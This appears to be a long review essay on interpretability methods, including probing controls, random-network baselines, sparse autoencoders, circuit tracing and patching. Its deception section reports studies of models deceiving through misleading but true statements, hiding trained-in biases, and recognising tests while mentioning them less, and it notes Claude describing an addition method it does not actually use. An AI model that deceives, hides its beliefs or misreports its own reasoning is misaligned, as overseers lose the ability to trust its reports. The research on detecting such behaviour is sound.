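A linear probe reached 97.2% accuracy on real parts of speech and 71.2% on random labels. The difference, called selectivity, was 26.0 points. A probe with a hidden layer of 1,000 units reached 97.3% and 92.8%, for a selectivity of only 4.5. Because it predicted random labels almost as well as parts of speech, its accuracy is weak evidence about what ELMo encodes. Cutting the hidden layer to 10 units raised selectivity to 16.6 and lowered part-of-speech accuracy by 0.1 points.

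Control tasks can also change which layer looks best. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that individual words may be easier to recognise in the first layer, so researchers who choose a layer by accuracy alone could be choosing the one where a probe can most easily memorise.

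Selectivity is more useful as a warning than as a measurement, because the grammatical task and its control differ in more than their labels. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) points out that "love" can be a noun or a verb in real text but always has the same label in the control task. Memorising each word's label is therefore the best strategy for the control task but a poor one for the grammatical task.

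A more useful control tests for a particular shortcut. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to predict whether patching in an activation from a model's written reasoning would succeed. Patching succeeded more often with activations from early in the reasoning, so a probe could do well just by detecting position. The control shuffled the labels among activations at the same position. Probes trained on the real labels beat those trained on shuffled labels by an average of 0.284 AUROC in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 in Qwen 2.5 7B, a gap that position cannot explain.

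Barez and colleagues write that high selectivity indicates that a representation genuinely encodes the property. That seems too strong. A probe meant to detect tests, but which actually responds to lettered answer options, would easily beat a control with random labels because the activations do contain information about the options. The control would rule out memorisation, but the probe would still be mislabelled as a test detector.

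### The dead salmon

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found spots in the salmon's brain that predicted the emotions in the photographs. The researchers had tested many spots without correcting for the number of tests, so some matched by chance.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) collects similar results from neural networks with random weights, which have learned nothing. On such networks, saliency maps can still look plausible, probes can still recover information, and SAEs still find features that seem interpretable. Searches for circuits also return explanations, as do methods that match a network to a simpler algorithm. The problem therefore affects the explanation agenda as much as the measurement agenda.

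A probe can do better than chance on a random network because the network scrambles the same input the same way every time. Film reviews that contain "terrible" still produce activations that a probe can learn to recognise. The probe's accuracy shows that the words carry sentiment, which was already known.

The paper proposes comparing the trained network with many copies that have the same architecture but random weights. The researcher runs the whole analysis on each copy and calculates

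p = (1 + k) / (B + 1)

where B is the number of random copies and k is the number that score at least as well as the trained network. If none of 100 copies does, p is 1/101, or about 0.01. Twenty copies are enough to get below the conventional threshold of 0.05.

The paper tries this on three probing tasks. On film-review sentiment, probes on every layer of BERT, a 2018 language model, clearly beat guessing, but no layer was statistically distinguishable from the random copies. On parts of speech, only the middle layers were distinguishable from them. In the third task, a probe predicted the latitude and longitude of places from the activations for their names in Pythia-160M. Before the first layer, the probe explained about 45% of the variation. Random layers reduced this to about 38%, while the trained layers increased it slightly. By the last layers, the trained model was well ahead of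 the random ones, which is reasonable evidence that it had learned something about geography beyond what the names supplied.

BERT's early layers do contain information about parts of speech. Much of it is already in the list of numbers for each word, and random layers preserve it. A developer who wants to flag dangerous requests may not care whether the probe detects something the model worked out or something already present in the words. But a developer who says that the model *believes* it is being tested is making a claim about what the model has learned, and needs the comparison with random layers to support it.

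### Does the model use it?

The most direct way to test whether a model uses some information is to remove it. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) did this with BERT in *Amnesic Probing*. They trained a linear probe for a grammatical property, projected the probe's directions out of the activations, trained another probe on what remained, and repeated this until no linear probe could beat always guessing the most common label. Then they measured how well BERT still predicted words. Before any removal, it predicted about 94% correctly.

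| Property removed | Probe accuracy before removal | Always guessing the commonest label | Words predicted after removal | Words predicted after removing as many random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech (12 types) | 92.3% | 31.8% | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Part of speech (45 types) | 89.5% | 13.2% | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Names of people, places etc. | 93.5% | 86.1% | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 59.3% | 94.2% | 93.8% |

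Elazar and colleagues tested six properties and found almost no correlation between a probe's accuracy and how much BERT needed the information. For example, a probe detected the starts of phrases well, but removing that information did not harm BERT's performance.

The last column shows random directions as a control, because deleting almost anything from an activation can do damage. For the 45 parts of speech, random deletion alone reduced word prediction to 56.5%, so only the further fall to 12.3% counts as evidence of use. A second control tests whether the removal also deleted other information. Elazar and colleagues gave the deleted property back as an extra input and retrained the final step. This fully restored word prediction for the 12 parts of speech and nearly restored it for the 45, to 92.7%. For grammatical relations such as subject and object, which took 738 directions to remove,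 it restored word prediction to only 73.8%, so the removal had evidently destroyed other information too.

The finding about phrases is also limited to an experiment in which BERT could see the word it was predicting. When Elazar and colleagues hid the word, as in BERT's original training, removing information about where phrases start lowered accuracy from 57.7% to 56.9%, and removing information about where they end lowered it to 56.2%. Both drops were larger than those from random deletion, so BERT seems to use phrase boundaries a little when the word is hidden.

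Even if erasing information didn't harm a network's performance, that would be weak evidence that the network doesn't use it. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* describes a tiny network that copies its input, a 0 or a 1, to two places, A and B, and outputs 1 if either contains a 1. The network uses A, but erasing A doesn't change the output because B still holds a copy of the input. Large networks have backups of this kind. Researchers may do better to change the information instead of deleting it, as *Counterfactual Interventions Reveal the Causal Effect of Relative Clause Representations* (2021) did in a study of how models make verbs agree with their subjects.

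Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, sort such evidence with a ladder that the computer scientist Judea Pearl devised for causal claims. Each rung asks a harder question, and evidence from a lower rung doesn't settle it. For evaluation awareness, the rungs might look like this:

| Rung | Question | Evidence needed | Still unknown |
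|---|---|---|---|
| Association | Do activations differ between tests and real requests? | Activations from labelled prompts | Whether the difference affects the answers |
| Intervention | Does changing the activations change how often the model refuses? | Steering or removal on many prompts | Whether the model normally refuses for this reason |
| Counterfactual | The model refused this prompt. Would it have answered if it hadn't taken it for a test? | A change to this run that removes the belief and nothing else | Whether the same is true of other prompts |

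A probe's accuracy is on the lowest rung and steering is on the middle one. Joshi and colleagues say that steering shows only that researchers have found a way to change the behaviour. The steering direction might mix several concepts, or use a route that the model doesn't normally take.

Counterfactual claims should be easier to test in a neural network than in medicine, since a researcher can rerun the same prompt with one activation changed. But it is hard to know which change removes only the belief. Subtracting a direction might also make the model less cautious in general, in which case it would have answered because of that rather than because the belief was gone.

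Researchers often blur these distinctions in their wording. Joshi and colleagues reviewed 186 claims in 50 interpretability papers and found that about half could be read as stronger than their evidence. They call this a potential gap because it depends on how one understands verbs such as "encodes", which some researchers use without meaning anything causal.

### The trouble with deception

Evaluation awareness is a fairly easy case, because researchers at least know where each prompt came from. A deception probe needs examples of deception, and whether an output is deceptive depends on what the model believes and is trying to do.

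Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, tested two methods for reading a model's beliefs and found that both "fail to generalize in very basic ways". They also argued that such methods would probably fail for conceptual reasons even if models have beliefs. True sentences differ from false ones in other respects, such as how often people write them, so a probe that detects familiarity could be mistaken for one that detects belief.

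The word "belief" seems defensible for capable models. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025), a test of honesty, finds that larger models more often give consistent answers to related questions about what they hold true. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin (2026) inferred a single degree of belief from a model's answers and used it to predict the model's responses to new prompts, which worked well for highly capable models. In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024), Herrmann and Levinstein allow that models may track truth because it helps them choose what to write, but leave open whether models have any internal state that deserves to be called a belief. Predicting a model's answers by assigning it beliefs does not amount to finding those beliefs in its activations.

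Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) explain why the labels are hard to get in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*. They focus on strategic deception, in which a system tries to give someone a false belief to achieve a goal. Many supposed examples of this could have simpler explanations.

Some behaviour that looks deceptive may be a reflex. If researchers train a model to give wrong answers whenever the user's name is Alice, it has probably learned a response to the name and isn't trying to make Alice believe anything. A harder case is a model that summarised loan applications and was rewarded in training for favouring certain nationalities and penalised for mentioning nationality. It learned to describe applicants of other nationalities more critically. Researchers can't tell from the output alone whether it planned to hide what it was doing or just picked up a habit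 of harsher wording.

In other examples, the model may be treating the scene as fiction and not trying to deceive anyone. One prompt from *The MASK Benchmark* casts the model as a secret service agent who must tell the president whether there has been a security breach. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro replied with a false assurance, but also described its own ramrod-straight posture and steady voice, as a novelist might. When Smith and colleagues asked it who would probably write such prompts, it often guessed an AI safety researcher.

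The prompt may instead have changed what the model believes. Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a model from another company, and then found it very hard to convince it otherwise. Telling it to *pretend* to be Qwen did not have the same effect. If the first instruction really changed Gemini's belief about itself, its claim to be Qwen is a mistake rather than a lie.

These doubts apply to most of the data that researchers use to train deception probes, including Bajwa and Poesio's, which used an instruction describing the assistant to the model as deceptive. Nobody has a set of examples known to be spontaneous strategic deception. Smith and colleagues admit that a probe might still work on such deception, but at present there is no way to check.

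One possible solution is to look for statements that the model believes to be false, whatever its motive. Smith and colleagues see some promise in this and suggest it could catch every case of strategic deception, since deceiving requires the ability to say false things. But in experiments on three open models, Berger (2026), in *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception*, found that some reliably deceived with statements that were misleading but not false, which even a perfect lie detector could miss.

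Instances of deception may also have no internal state in common for a probe to detect. A chess program can often attack by moving one piece out of another's way without having a component for that tactic, because it chooses every move through a general search. Smith and colleagues use this example to suggest that deception might likewise be a pattern in a model's behavior with no shared internal cause. They don't think a language model works just like a chess program, but this possibility means better labels would not guarantee a working probe.

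### Is the cost only postponed?

Gerard Boxo argues in *No Free Lunch on Pragmatic Interpretability* that researchers who use probes to avoid the work of understanding a model's mechanisms face that work again when they try to validate the probe. He has no objection to probes for jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's safety training), because people can read the text and judge whether the probe was right. Reading the text isn't enough to judge a probe for internal deception, so he thinks evaluating one will require progress in either mechanistic interpretability or behavioural testing.

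His argument is convincing about the work that validation requires, but less so about who has to do it. He acknowledges that better behavioural tests might be enough. Even a complete circuit wouldn't automatically show that the label is right, because somebody would still have to decide whether what it computes amounts to an intention to deceive. Smith and colleagues note that many of the problems they describe would also affect a method that questions the model directly. Researchers may also have to repeat the validation, since optimising a model against a probe can weaken the probe.

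Researchers have three main ways to make this easier. The first is to build model organisms, which are models trained to have a known flaw. Smith and colleagues began their project with high hopes for these but became less optimistic, because training a model to lie may only give it a reflex. The second is to train a model on invented documents in which some claim is true, hoping that the model will come to believe it. This doesn't always work, especially when the claim is implausible, and checking whether it worked again requires finding out what the model believes. If the model has also learned to hide the belief, asking won't help. The third is to train models to have beliefs that show up in other behaviour, and Smith and colleagues are more hopeful about this. For example, researchers have trained models to believe that the user is a man or a woman and not to say so directly, and the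 belief still affects their answers.

Model organisms may be most useful for rejecting probes. For example, Donnelly and colleagues tried ten probes on their model organism, and all ten proved unreliable. Such failures are informative even if a success would not have shown that a probe works on deception that nobody planted.

A second approach is to check whether independent methods agree, which is stronger evidence when the methods would fail for different reasons. When a model writes in its reasoning that it intends to mislead someone, the case is usually easy to label, and a probe that fires in the same cases gains some credibility. But a probe that researchers have checked only on such cases may just be detecting words about deceiving, and could miss a model that deceives without writing about it. The newer Claude Opus model gives some reason to worry about this, because it recognised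 more tests than its predecessor but mentioned fewer.

The third approach is to run causal tests. If a dog whines to be let out and then just plays in the garden, its owner can look sceptical next time and see whether the dog changes its approach. Researchers can vary what a model has reason to think about its audience and see whether its false statements change accordingly. They can also remove the probe's direction and check whether the model becomes more truthful than it does when they remove a random direction. Smith and colleagues are optimistic about models that act as agents, because an agent's actions can contradict its words. A model in a conversation can also contradict itself, but it is hard to know which statement it believed.

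### Tracing what a probe reads

Boxo presents understanding as necessary for trusting a probe. Understanding the probe's inputs may be enough, and that is a much smaller job than understanding the model. In *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) attempted this for probes of toxicity, sentiment, reasoning and truthfulness in two small models, Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B. They used circuit tracing, which breaks a model's computation into sparse features and estimates how much each contributes to a chosen number, normally the next token's score. They traced the probe's score instead.

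The results from Gemma are a reason to be cautious about assuming that a probe measures only what its name suggests. The toxicity probe depended heavily on two features in the first layer, one for insults about people's intelligence and one for swear words and slurs. The most informative feature for sentiment was about equally active on positive and negative reviews, so it probably identified the kind of text. A feature for comparisons such as "formal or casual" appeared in 71 of the reasoning prompts and in none of those that only required recalling a fact. For truthfulness, one important feature responded to place names, perhaps because many of the false statements put a city in the wrong country. All four probes could be accurate on their own datasets while getting part of their score from the topic or format of the text.

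Palit and colleagues also compared the features behind the probe's score with those behind the next token. Removing the features that mattered only for the toxicity probe's score cut its average from 102.5 to 41.3 and never changed the next token. Removing those that mattered only for the next token changed that token every time and left the probe's average score at 101.8. So a toxicity probe can give a high reading on a model about to write something harmless, for instance when it processes an insult quoted in a harassment report.

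They conclude that knowing and saying use separate circuits, which goes further than their evidence. They looked at one token at a time, and information that doesn't affect the next word might still affect later text. The separation was also less clear for truthfulness. In Gemma, removing the probe's features changed a quarter of the next tokens, and in Llama it didn't lower the truthfulness score. The features come from an approximation of the model, so the trace will miss anything the approximation leaves out.

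None of the four probes was designed to detect deception. Tracing a deception probe in the same way might show that it relies on the style of fiction or on the word "pretend", which would be reason enough to reject it. If it relied on nothing so obvious, researchers would still need cases of real deception to find out what the features it did rely on meant.

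## How do researchers get from activations to an explanation?

To trace a probe's score back to features, Palit and colleagues needed methods that other researchers had developed for breaking activations into features and following the features' effects through a network. These methods are part of reverse engineering, which Sharkey and colleagues divide into three steps: splitting the network into parts, describing the parts, and testing the descriptions. If a test fails, researchers revise the descriptions or choose different parts.

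### Finding the parts

Neurons are the obvious parts to start with, and much of the early work on vision networks studied them one at a time. But most neurons respond to several unrelated things, so no short description fits them. Attention heads have the same problem.

A network with two neurons shows how superposition could cause this. Suppose the network represents three concepts by the directions (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). If only the first concept is present, the activation is (1, 0), and its scores along the three directions are 1, −0.5 and −0.5. A later layer can identify the concept by ignoring negative scores. But the first neuron's value depends on all three concepts, so it is hard to interpret on its own. If all three concepts are present at once, the directions add up to (0, 0) and the information is lost. Superposition therefore works best for concepts that rarely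 occur together.

Older statistical methods can't find these directions, because they return at most as many directions as there are dimensions, which here is two. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) can find more. It is a small network with two layers:

f = ReLU(W_enc·h + b_enc)

ĥ = W_dec·f + b_dec

ReLU turns negative numbers into zero. The list f gives the strength of each feature and is usually much longer than the activation h. Each column of W_dec is one feature's direction, so ĥ is a weighted sum of directions that should come close to h. Over many saved activations, training minimises

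loss = ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σᵢ |fᵢ|

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is the sparsity penalty, which pushes most of the strengths to zero, and λ sets the balance between the two terms. Researchers usually hold the columns of W_dec at length 1, since otherwise training could reduce the penalty by shrinking the strengths and lengthening the columns.

The penalty influences which features the SAE finds, and the sparser description it favors is not always clearer. Suppose the first two concepts in the example often occur together, giving the activation (0.5, 0.87). Describing this with two features of strength 1 adds a penalty of 2λ. A single feature that points along (0.5, 0.87) adds only λ, so the penalty favors learning the combination as if it were one concept. Sharkey and colleagues describe a related problem, in which a feature for words beginning with "e" stays off for "elephant"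 because a separate elephant feature is active instead.

### Linking features across layers

An SAE describes what an activation contains, but not how the network computed it. A transcoder has the same two-layer architecture as an SAE, but is trained to predict an MLP's output from the MLP's input, so researchers can use it as a more readable substitute for the MLP.

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, a methods paper from Anthropic, used a version called a cross-layer transcoder. Each of its features reads the residual stream at one layer and can write to the MLP outputs at that layer and every later one:

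a(ℓ) = JumpReLU(W_enc(ℓ)·x(ℓ))

ŷ(ℓ) = Σ W_dec(ℓ′→ℓ)·a(ℓ′), summed over all layers ℓ′ up to ℓ

Here x(ℓ) is the residual stream at layer ℓ, a(ℓ) the list of feature strengths, and ŷ(ℓ) the prediction of the real MLP output y(ℓ). JumpReLU sets every value below a threshold to zero. The training loss again combines an error term and a sparsity term:

loss = Σ ‖ŷ(ℓ) − y(ℓ)‖² + λ Σ tanh(c·‖W_dec,i‖·aᵢ)

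The tanh function levels off at 1, so the penalty comes close to counting the active features and charges little extra for strong ones.

To study one prompt, Ameisen and colleagues put the transcoder in place of the MLPs and add a correction wherever its prediction is wrong. They also freeze the attention patterns, which record how much each token attends to each other token, and the rescaling factors. Features then affect one another in a simple way. If a source feature s has strength a_s, and the weight connecting it to a target feature t is w, its effect on t is

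A(s→t) = a_s × w(s→t)

The input to t is exactly the sum of these effects. For example, if one source has strength 2.0 and weight 0.6, it contributes 1.2. If another has strength 0.5 and weight −1.0, it contributes −0.5, so t receives 0.7 in total. An attribution graph shows all these effects among the prompt's tokens, the active features, the corrections and the possible outputs. Even a short prompt can produce millions of connections. Pruning typically removes nine tenths of the nodes and loses about 20% of the behaviour explained. A researcher then groups similar features by hand.

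Researchers also need to describe each feature. They usually read the texts that activate it most and look at which output tokens it makes more likely. Sharkey and colleagues warn that these texts can suggest a plausible label even for an arbitrary direction, and that people have labeled the same direction very differently after seeing examples from different datasets.

An attribution graph shows what information the attention heads moved between tokens, but it also omits why they attended to those tokens. The substitute may even reach the right output through a different computation from the model's. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* demonstrates this in a toy model whose computation was known. The transcoder rewrote a computation of several steps as a sum of one-step computations, and the usual sparsity penalty favored this. Neuronpedia, a platform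 for interpretability research, reports that several groups have rebuilt the method for open models and reproduced many of Anthropic's findings. That makes a mistake by one laboratory less likely, but a flaw in the method could affect all the groups, so a graph is best treated as a hypothesis about the original model.

### Patching and ablation

Researchers test such hypotheses by changing part of the network during a run. Ablation removes a component's contribution by setting its output to zero or to its average over other prompts. Patching replaces an activation with one from another run. Suppose a model is completing "The capital of France is", and a researcher copies in an activation from "The capital of Italy is". If the answer changes to "Rome", that activation carried information about the country. The experiment can't detect information that the two prompts share, such as that the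 answer should be a city.

Path patching is a narrower version of patching that changes only what one component sends to another. Attribution patching reduces computation by using gradients to estimate the effect of every patch at once. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) notes that this method needs only two forward passes and one backward pass, whereas ordinary patching needs a forward pass for each component.

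Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, used these methods to study how GPT-2 small, an early language model, completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". They measured the logit difference, the model's raw score for "Mary" minus its score for "John", which averaged 3.56 over many such sentences. Working backwards from the output, they found three "name mover" heads that copy a name into the answer. They then used path patching to trace back from these to four heads that turn the name movers' attention away from "John", and from those to heads that detect that "John" has appeared before. The full circuit has 26 heads.

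To judge the circuit, they ran it alone, with every other head replaced by its average output. Write F(M) for the logit difference of the whole model, F(C) for that of the circuit, and C∖K for the circuit without some set of heads K. Their three standards have since become common in circuit research:

- Faithfulness requires |F(M) − F(C)| to be small. The gap was 0.46, so the circuit kept 87% of the model's performance.
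- Completeness requires |F(C∖K) − F(M∖K)| to be small whichever heads K are removed from both.
- Minimality requires every head to matter. For each one there should be some K such that removing the head from C∖K clearly changes the result. Every head in the circuit changed it by at least 1% of the original logit difference.

A circuit could be faithful and still leave out the network's backup heads, so researchers also test for completeness. When Wang and colleagues ablated all three name movers, the logit difference fell by only 5% because other heads took over. Their full circuit includes eight of these backups, and it performed much like the model when random sets or whole classes of heads were removed from both. But a search for the removals that made the two differ most found gaps of up to 3.09, or 87% of the model's original score, so the circuit is still missing something.

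Circuits can also be large. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026) applies the same standards to how a model learns a task from examples in its prompt. On one kind of task, the intact model's margin in favor of the correct label was 0.55. A circuit of 79 heads kept about 60% of that margin, and it took 189 heads to match the model. The larger circuit exceeded the intact model's margin by 0.89, perhaps because it leaves out heads that reduce the margin. Under the definition of faithfulness above, that excess would also count as a gap between the circuit and the model.

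A circuit found in one model may not describe other models that behave the same way. He, Wu and colleagues (2026) compared ten training runs of one language model, differing only in their random starting point, in *The price of knowing how a network computes*. For the same task, the smallest sufficient set of attention heads had one head in one run and five in another, with accuracies of 99% and 97%. The number of heads also depends on how much performance counts as sufficient. When a set fell just short of the threshold, estimates from 100 prompts wrongly passed it 38% of the time.

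Patching one component at a time can also miss interactions between components. Suppose changing head A by a and head B by b changes the logit difference by a + b + 3ab. Patching A alone shows only a, and patching B alone shows only b, so neither reveals the 3ab term. Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan (2026), in *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?*, prove similar results for idealised cases in which one component feeds the other. They also examined 185 runs of three real models. Single patches never missed the interaction completely, but in 171 runs an interaction that the connection predicted was more than ten times as visible when both components changed together. For one connection in the name circuit, this limitation did not matter, because changing a head that directs the name movers' attention altered the effect of a name mover's output by a median of only 2.62%.

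### A finished explanation: adding modulo 113

The most complete explanations are of small networks. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer to add two numbers and give the remainder after division by 113. They trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs, and it learned to answer nearly all the others correctly.

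For each frequency k, the network places the number n on a circle at the angle 2πkn/113 and stores the cosine and sine of that angle. Adding 113 to n adds k full turns and returns to the same point, as arithmetic with remainders requires. This network uses the frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.

The sum of 60 and 70 is 130, so the correct answer modulo 113 is 17. At frequency 14, each step of 1 is 14/113 of a turn, or about 44.6°. With full turns removed, 60 is at x = 156.1° and 70 is at y = 242.1°.

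| | Cosine | Sine |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | −0.914 | 0.405 |
| 70 | −0.468 | −0.884 |

The attention and MLP layers multiply these values and combine them according to two identities from school trigonometry:

cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y ≈ 0.43 + 0.36 = 0.79

sin(x + y) = sin x cos y + cos x sin y ≈ −0.19 + 0.81 = 0.62

These are the cosine and sine of 38.2°, which is also where the number 17 lies. The network's last step gives each candidate answer c a score that depends on how far it is from this angle:

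score(c) = Σ cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113), summed over the five frequencies

For the correct answer, every angle is zero and every cosine is 1. One frequency would not be enough to identify that answer, because at frequency 14 eight steps make 356.8°, almost a full turn, so the wrong answer 25 scores 0.998. The other frequencies distinguish 25 from the correct answer.

| Candidate | k = 14 | k = 35 | k = 41 | k = 42 | k = 52 | Total |
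|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17 (correct) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 5.00 |
| 18 | 0.71 | −0.37 | −0.65 | −0.69 | −0.97 | −1.97 |
| 25 | 1.00 | −0.99 | 0.82 | 0.99 | −0.42 | 1.40 |
| 33 | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.34 | 0.94 | −0.65 | 2.59 |

The table weights the frequencies equally, whereas the real network gives each its own weight. With equal weights, no wrong answer scores above 2.59.

Nanda and colleagues had four kinds of evidence that the network works this way. The initial representations of the numbers contained only six non-negligible frequencies, and later parts of the network used five of them. The weights from the MLP to the output consisted almost entirely of ten directions, a cosine and a sine for each of the five frequencies. When they read the MLP's activations along those directions, they found cos(x + y) and sin(x + y), which explained 93% to 98% of the variance. For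 433 of the 512 individual neurons, a simple formula in one frequency explained more than 85% of the variance.

The last kind of evidence came from ablation. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the output seriously hurt the network's performance, while removing any other frequency did not. Removing everything except the five reduced the network's loss, a measure of its error, by 70%. Deleting the ten directions from the MLP's activations made the network perform worse than random guessing. The researchers also replaced the 433 neurons with their formulas, which raised the loss by 3% and did not affect accuracy.

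This is much stronger than showing that a circuit keeps most of a model's performance, because the formulas predict what individual neurons do and can replace them. But the formula for the output leaves 5% of the output's variance unexplained, and 79 neurons lack a good fit. The explanation is also specific to particular networks. Nanda and colleagues found the same algorithm when they changed the number of layers or the modulus, but *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) reports that other training settings produce different circuits.

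The explanation also let Nanda and colleagues track how the circuit formed during training. The network first memorised its training pairs and much later suddenly began to answer new ones, a pattern called grokking. The researchers tested how well the network performed at different points in training using only the five frequencies. They found that the circuit formed gradually between about 1,400 and 9,400 passes through the data, while performance on new pairs stayed poor. The sudden improvement came afterwards, as the network discarded what it had memorised. However, they needed the finished network to know which frequencies to track, so they could use this measure to explain the jump but not to predict it.

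### A partial explanation: 36 + 59

Large models also do addition, alongside many other computations. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, used attribution graphs to study how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "36+59=". The graph has two main paths. One adds approximate values, combining a number near 36 with a number near 60 to get a sum near 92. The other uses the last digits, 6 and 9, to get a sum that ends in 5, and the two results together give 95.

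The model gets from 6 and 9 to 5 through what Lindsey and colleagues call a lookup-table feature, which is active when one number ends in 6 and the other in 9. Ameisen and colleagues explain why the model needs this step. A feature adds up separate contributions from the two numbers before applying its threshold. Suppose a feature for "the sum is 5" is active for both 1 + 4 and 2 + 3. Its total input for those two problems equals its total input for 1 + 3 and 2 + 4, because both pairs of problems contain the same numbers in the same positions. If that total is positive, the feature must also be active for 1 + 3 or 2 + 4, where it would be wrong. The model therefore has to recognise particular pairs of numbers first.

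To test the graph, Ameisen and colleagues reversed groups of features in the original model. Reversing "ends in 6" suppressed the last-digit path and left the rough-size path mostly intact. The model then answered 98, which has the right tens digit and the last digit of 9 + 9. By the same logic, reversing "ends in 9" should have given 92, but the model answered 91. The separation into two paths is well supported, but the graph evidently doesn't capture everything that determines the last digit.

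Lindsey and colleagues also found the lookup-table feature in texts that don't look like arithmetic. In one, the model was about to write the year of a journal article. The journal's volume number was 36, and adding that to 1959 gives 1995. When they replaced the 6-and-9 feature with one for 9 and 9, the predicted year changed to 1998. This is good evidence for the label, which was based on simple sums but correctly predicted the effect in a very different text. Researchers have not explained how the model recognises that a citation calls for addition.

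When asked how it had got 95, Claude described the method taught in schools, adding 6 and 9 and carrying the 1. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model learned to explain addition from people's explanations, but learned to add separately.

Researchers don't entirely agree on how language models add. Kantamneni and Tegmark, in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied three mid-sized models and concluded that the models place numbers on a helix and combine them much as the small network combines angles. *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition* describes MLP layers that mainly estimate the size of the answer and attention layers that mainly work out remainders, such as whether the answer is odd or even. The two studies looked at different models, so both could be right. They also divided the models into different parts, which may explain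 some of the disagreement.

### What would a probe for the answer have found?

In the small network, a linear probe on the MLP's activations could have predicted the answer very accurately, because the network's own last step is a linear readout of the same kind. The probe's success would not have revealed the circles or the trigonometry. On the training pairs, it also might not have distinguished this network from an earlier version that had only memorised those pairs, even though the two versions behave very differently on new ones.

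For 36 + 59, a probe for the full answer could show at which layer 95 becomes readable. Separate probes for the last digit and the rough size might well have found both quantities, but only if somebody had thought to look for them. They still wouldn't have shown that the model combines the two. A probe could even have supported the wrong explanation. The rough size and the last digit together often reveal whether there was a carry, so a probe for "carried a 1" might score well in a model that never uses a carry. Researchers distinguished the two paths by reversing features. For somebody who only wants to know whether the model is about to write the right answer, the probe for the full answer would be enough.

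### Is patching a measurement too?

Erramilli (2026), in *Mechanistic Tomography*, argues that patching, ablation and attribution patching are all ways of measuring hidden quantities, and writes them in one form:

ỹ = Ax + w

Each row of A records which components a researcher changed in one experiment. The vector x lists the unknown effects of the components, ỹ lists the measured changes in the output, and w is the part of ỹ that Ax does not predict. If three heads have effects of 2, 0.5 and −1, changing the first and third together gives the row (1, 0, 1) and a predicted change of 2 − 1 = 1. If the measured change is 1.3, then w is 0.3.

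This lets researchers plan experiments as an engineer would. Erramilli studied a small model with 32 components to test, four of which accounted for nearly all the effect. Twelve experiments on groups of components were enough to predict the results of new experiments well. The framework can also correct the estimates from attribution patching, a method that takes little compute. For large changes to the same model, these estimates explained 82% of the variance in the true effects, and multiplying every estimate by the same fitted number raised this to 96%.

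A large w on new experiments suggests that effects don't simply add up. GPT-2's name circuit contains two heads that suppress copying of the name. Ablating them raised the logit difference by 2.270, and ablating the three name movers lowered it by 0.304. If the effects added up, ablating both groups would have raised it by 1.966, but it rose by only 0.136 because the opposing heads had little to suppress without the name movers. Kadu and colleagues' finding that single measurements carry over holds for one connection in this circuit but clearly fails for these two groups. Telling the two cases apart required changing both components at once.

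If Erramilli is right, both agendas involve measurement. A probe estimates whether a state is present, and patching estimates what a component does to the output. Both estimates depend on the prompts, can be wrong, and need checking on new data. The explanation agenda therefore has the same validation problems as probes.

Researchers need more than a list of effects to explain a mechanism. Erramilli says that the framework can't choose the components, and that this choice can change the result. He gives the example of a program that detects an A followed by a B. The effects add if one component already records "A then B". But if the components record only "the last token was A" and "this token is B", an additive model explains about half of the variance and only their product explains the rest, even though the program is the same. The framework also can't show that a successful intervention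 used the model's normal mechanism. For the name circuit, earlier research had identified the heads and their roles, and the new measurements showed which groups interact. In the network that adds modulo 113, ablation could show that five frequencies matter, but someone still had to recognise the trigonometric identities that connect them.

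## How much of a large model has been explained?

The network that adds modulo 113 has 512 neurons and a single task, so Nanda and colleagues could say fairly precisely how much of it they had explained. A large language model has hundreds of thousands of neurons or more, and nobody has a list of everything it does, so researchers use four partial measures. A model could score perfectly on any one of them and still be largely unexplained.

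| Measure | What it counts | What a perfect score would leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction error | How closely an SAE's features add up to the original activations | Whether these are the features the model uses |
| Loss after replacement | How much worse the model predicts text when the SAE's version replaces the original activations | How the model computes the features |
| Satisfying attribution graphs | The share of prompts for which a researcher can follow the main steps from input to output | Whether the same account holds for other prompts |
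| Predictive neuron descriptions | The share of neurons whose activity can be predicted from a short text | How the neurons work together |

### What an SAE leaves out

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) never reproduces a model's activations exactly. In *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2025) called the part it misses "dark matter" and found that a linear function of the original activation could predict about half of it, so it isn't just noise.

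Lower reconstruction error doesn't always mean a better dictionary, though. SAEs sometimes blend concepts that often occur together. In toy models whose true features are known, an SAE limited to a few active features at a time can reconstruct activations better with such blends than with the correct features.

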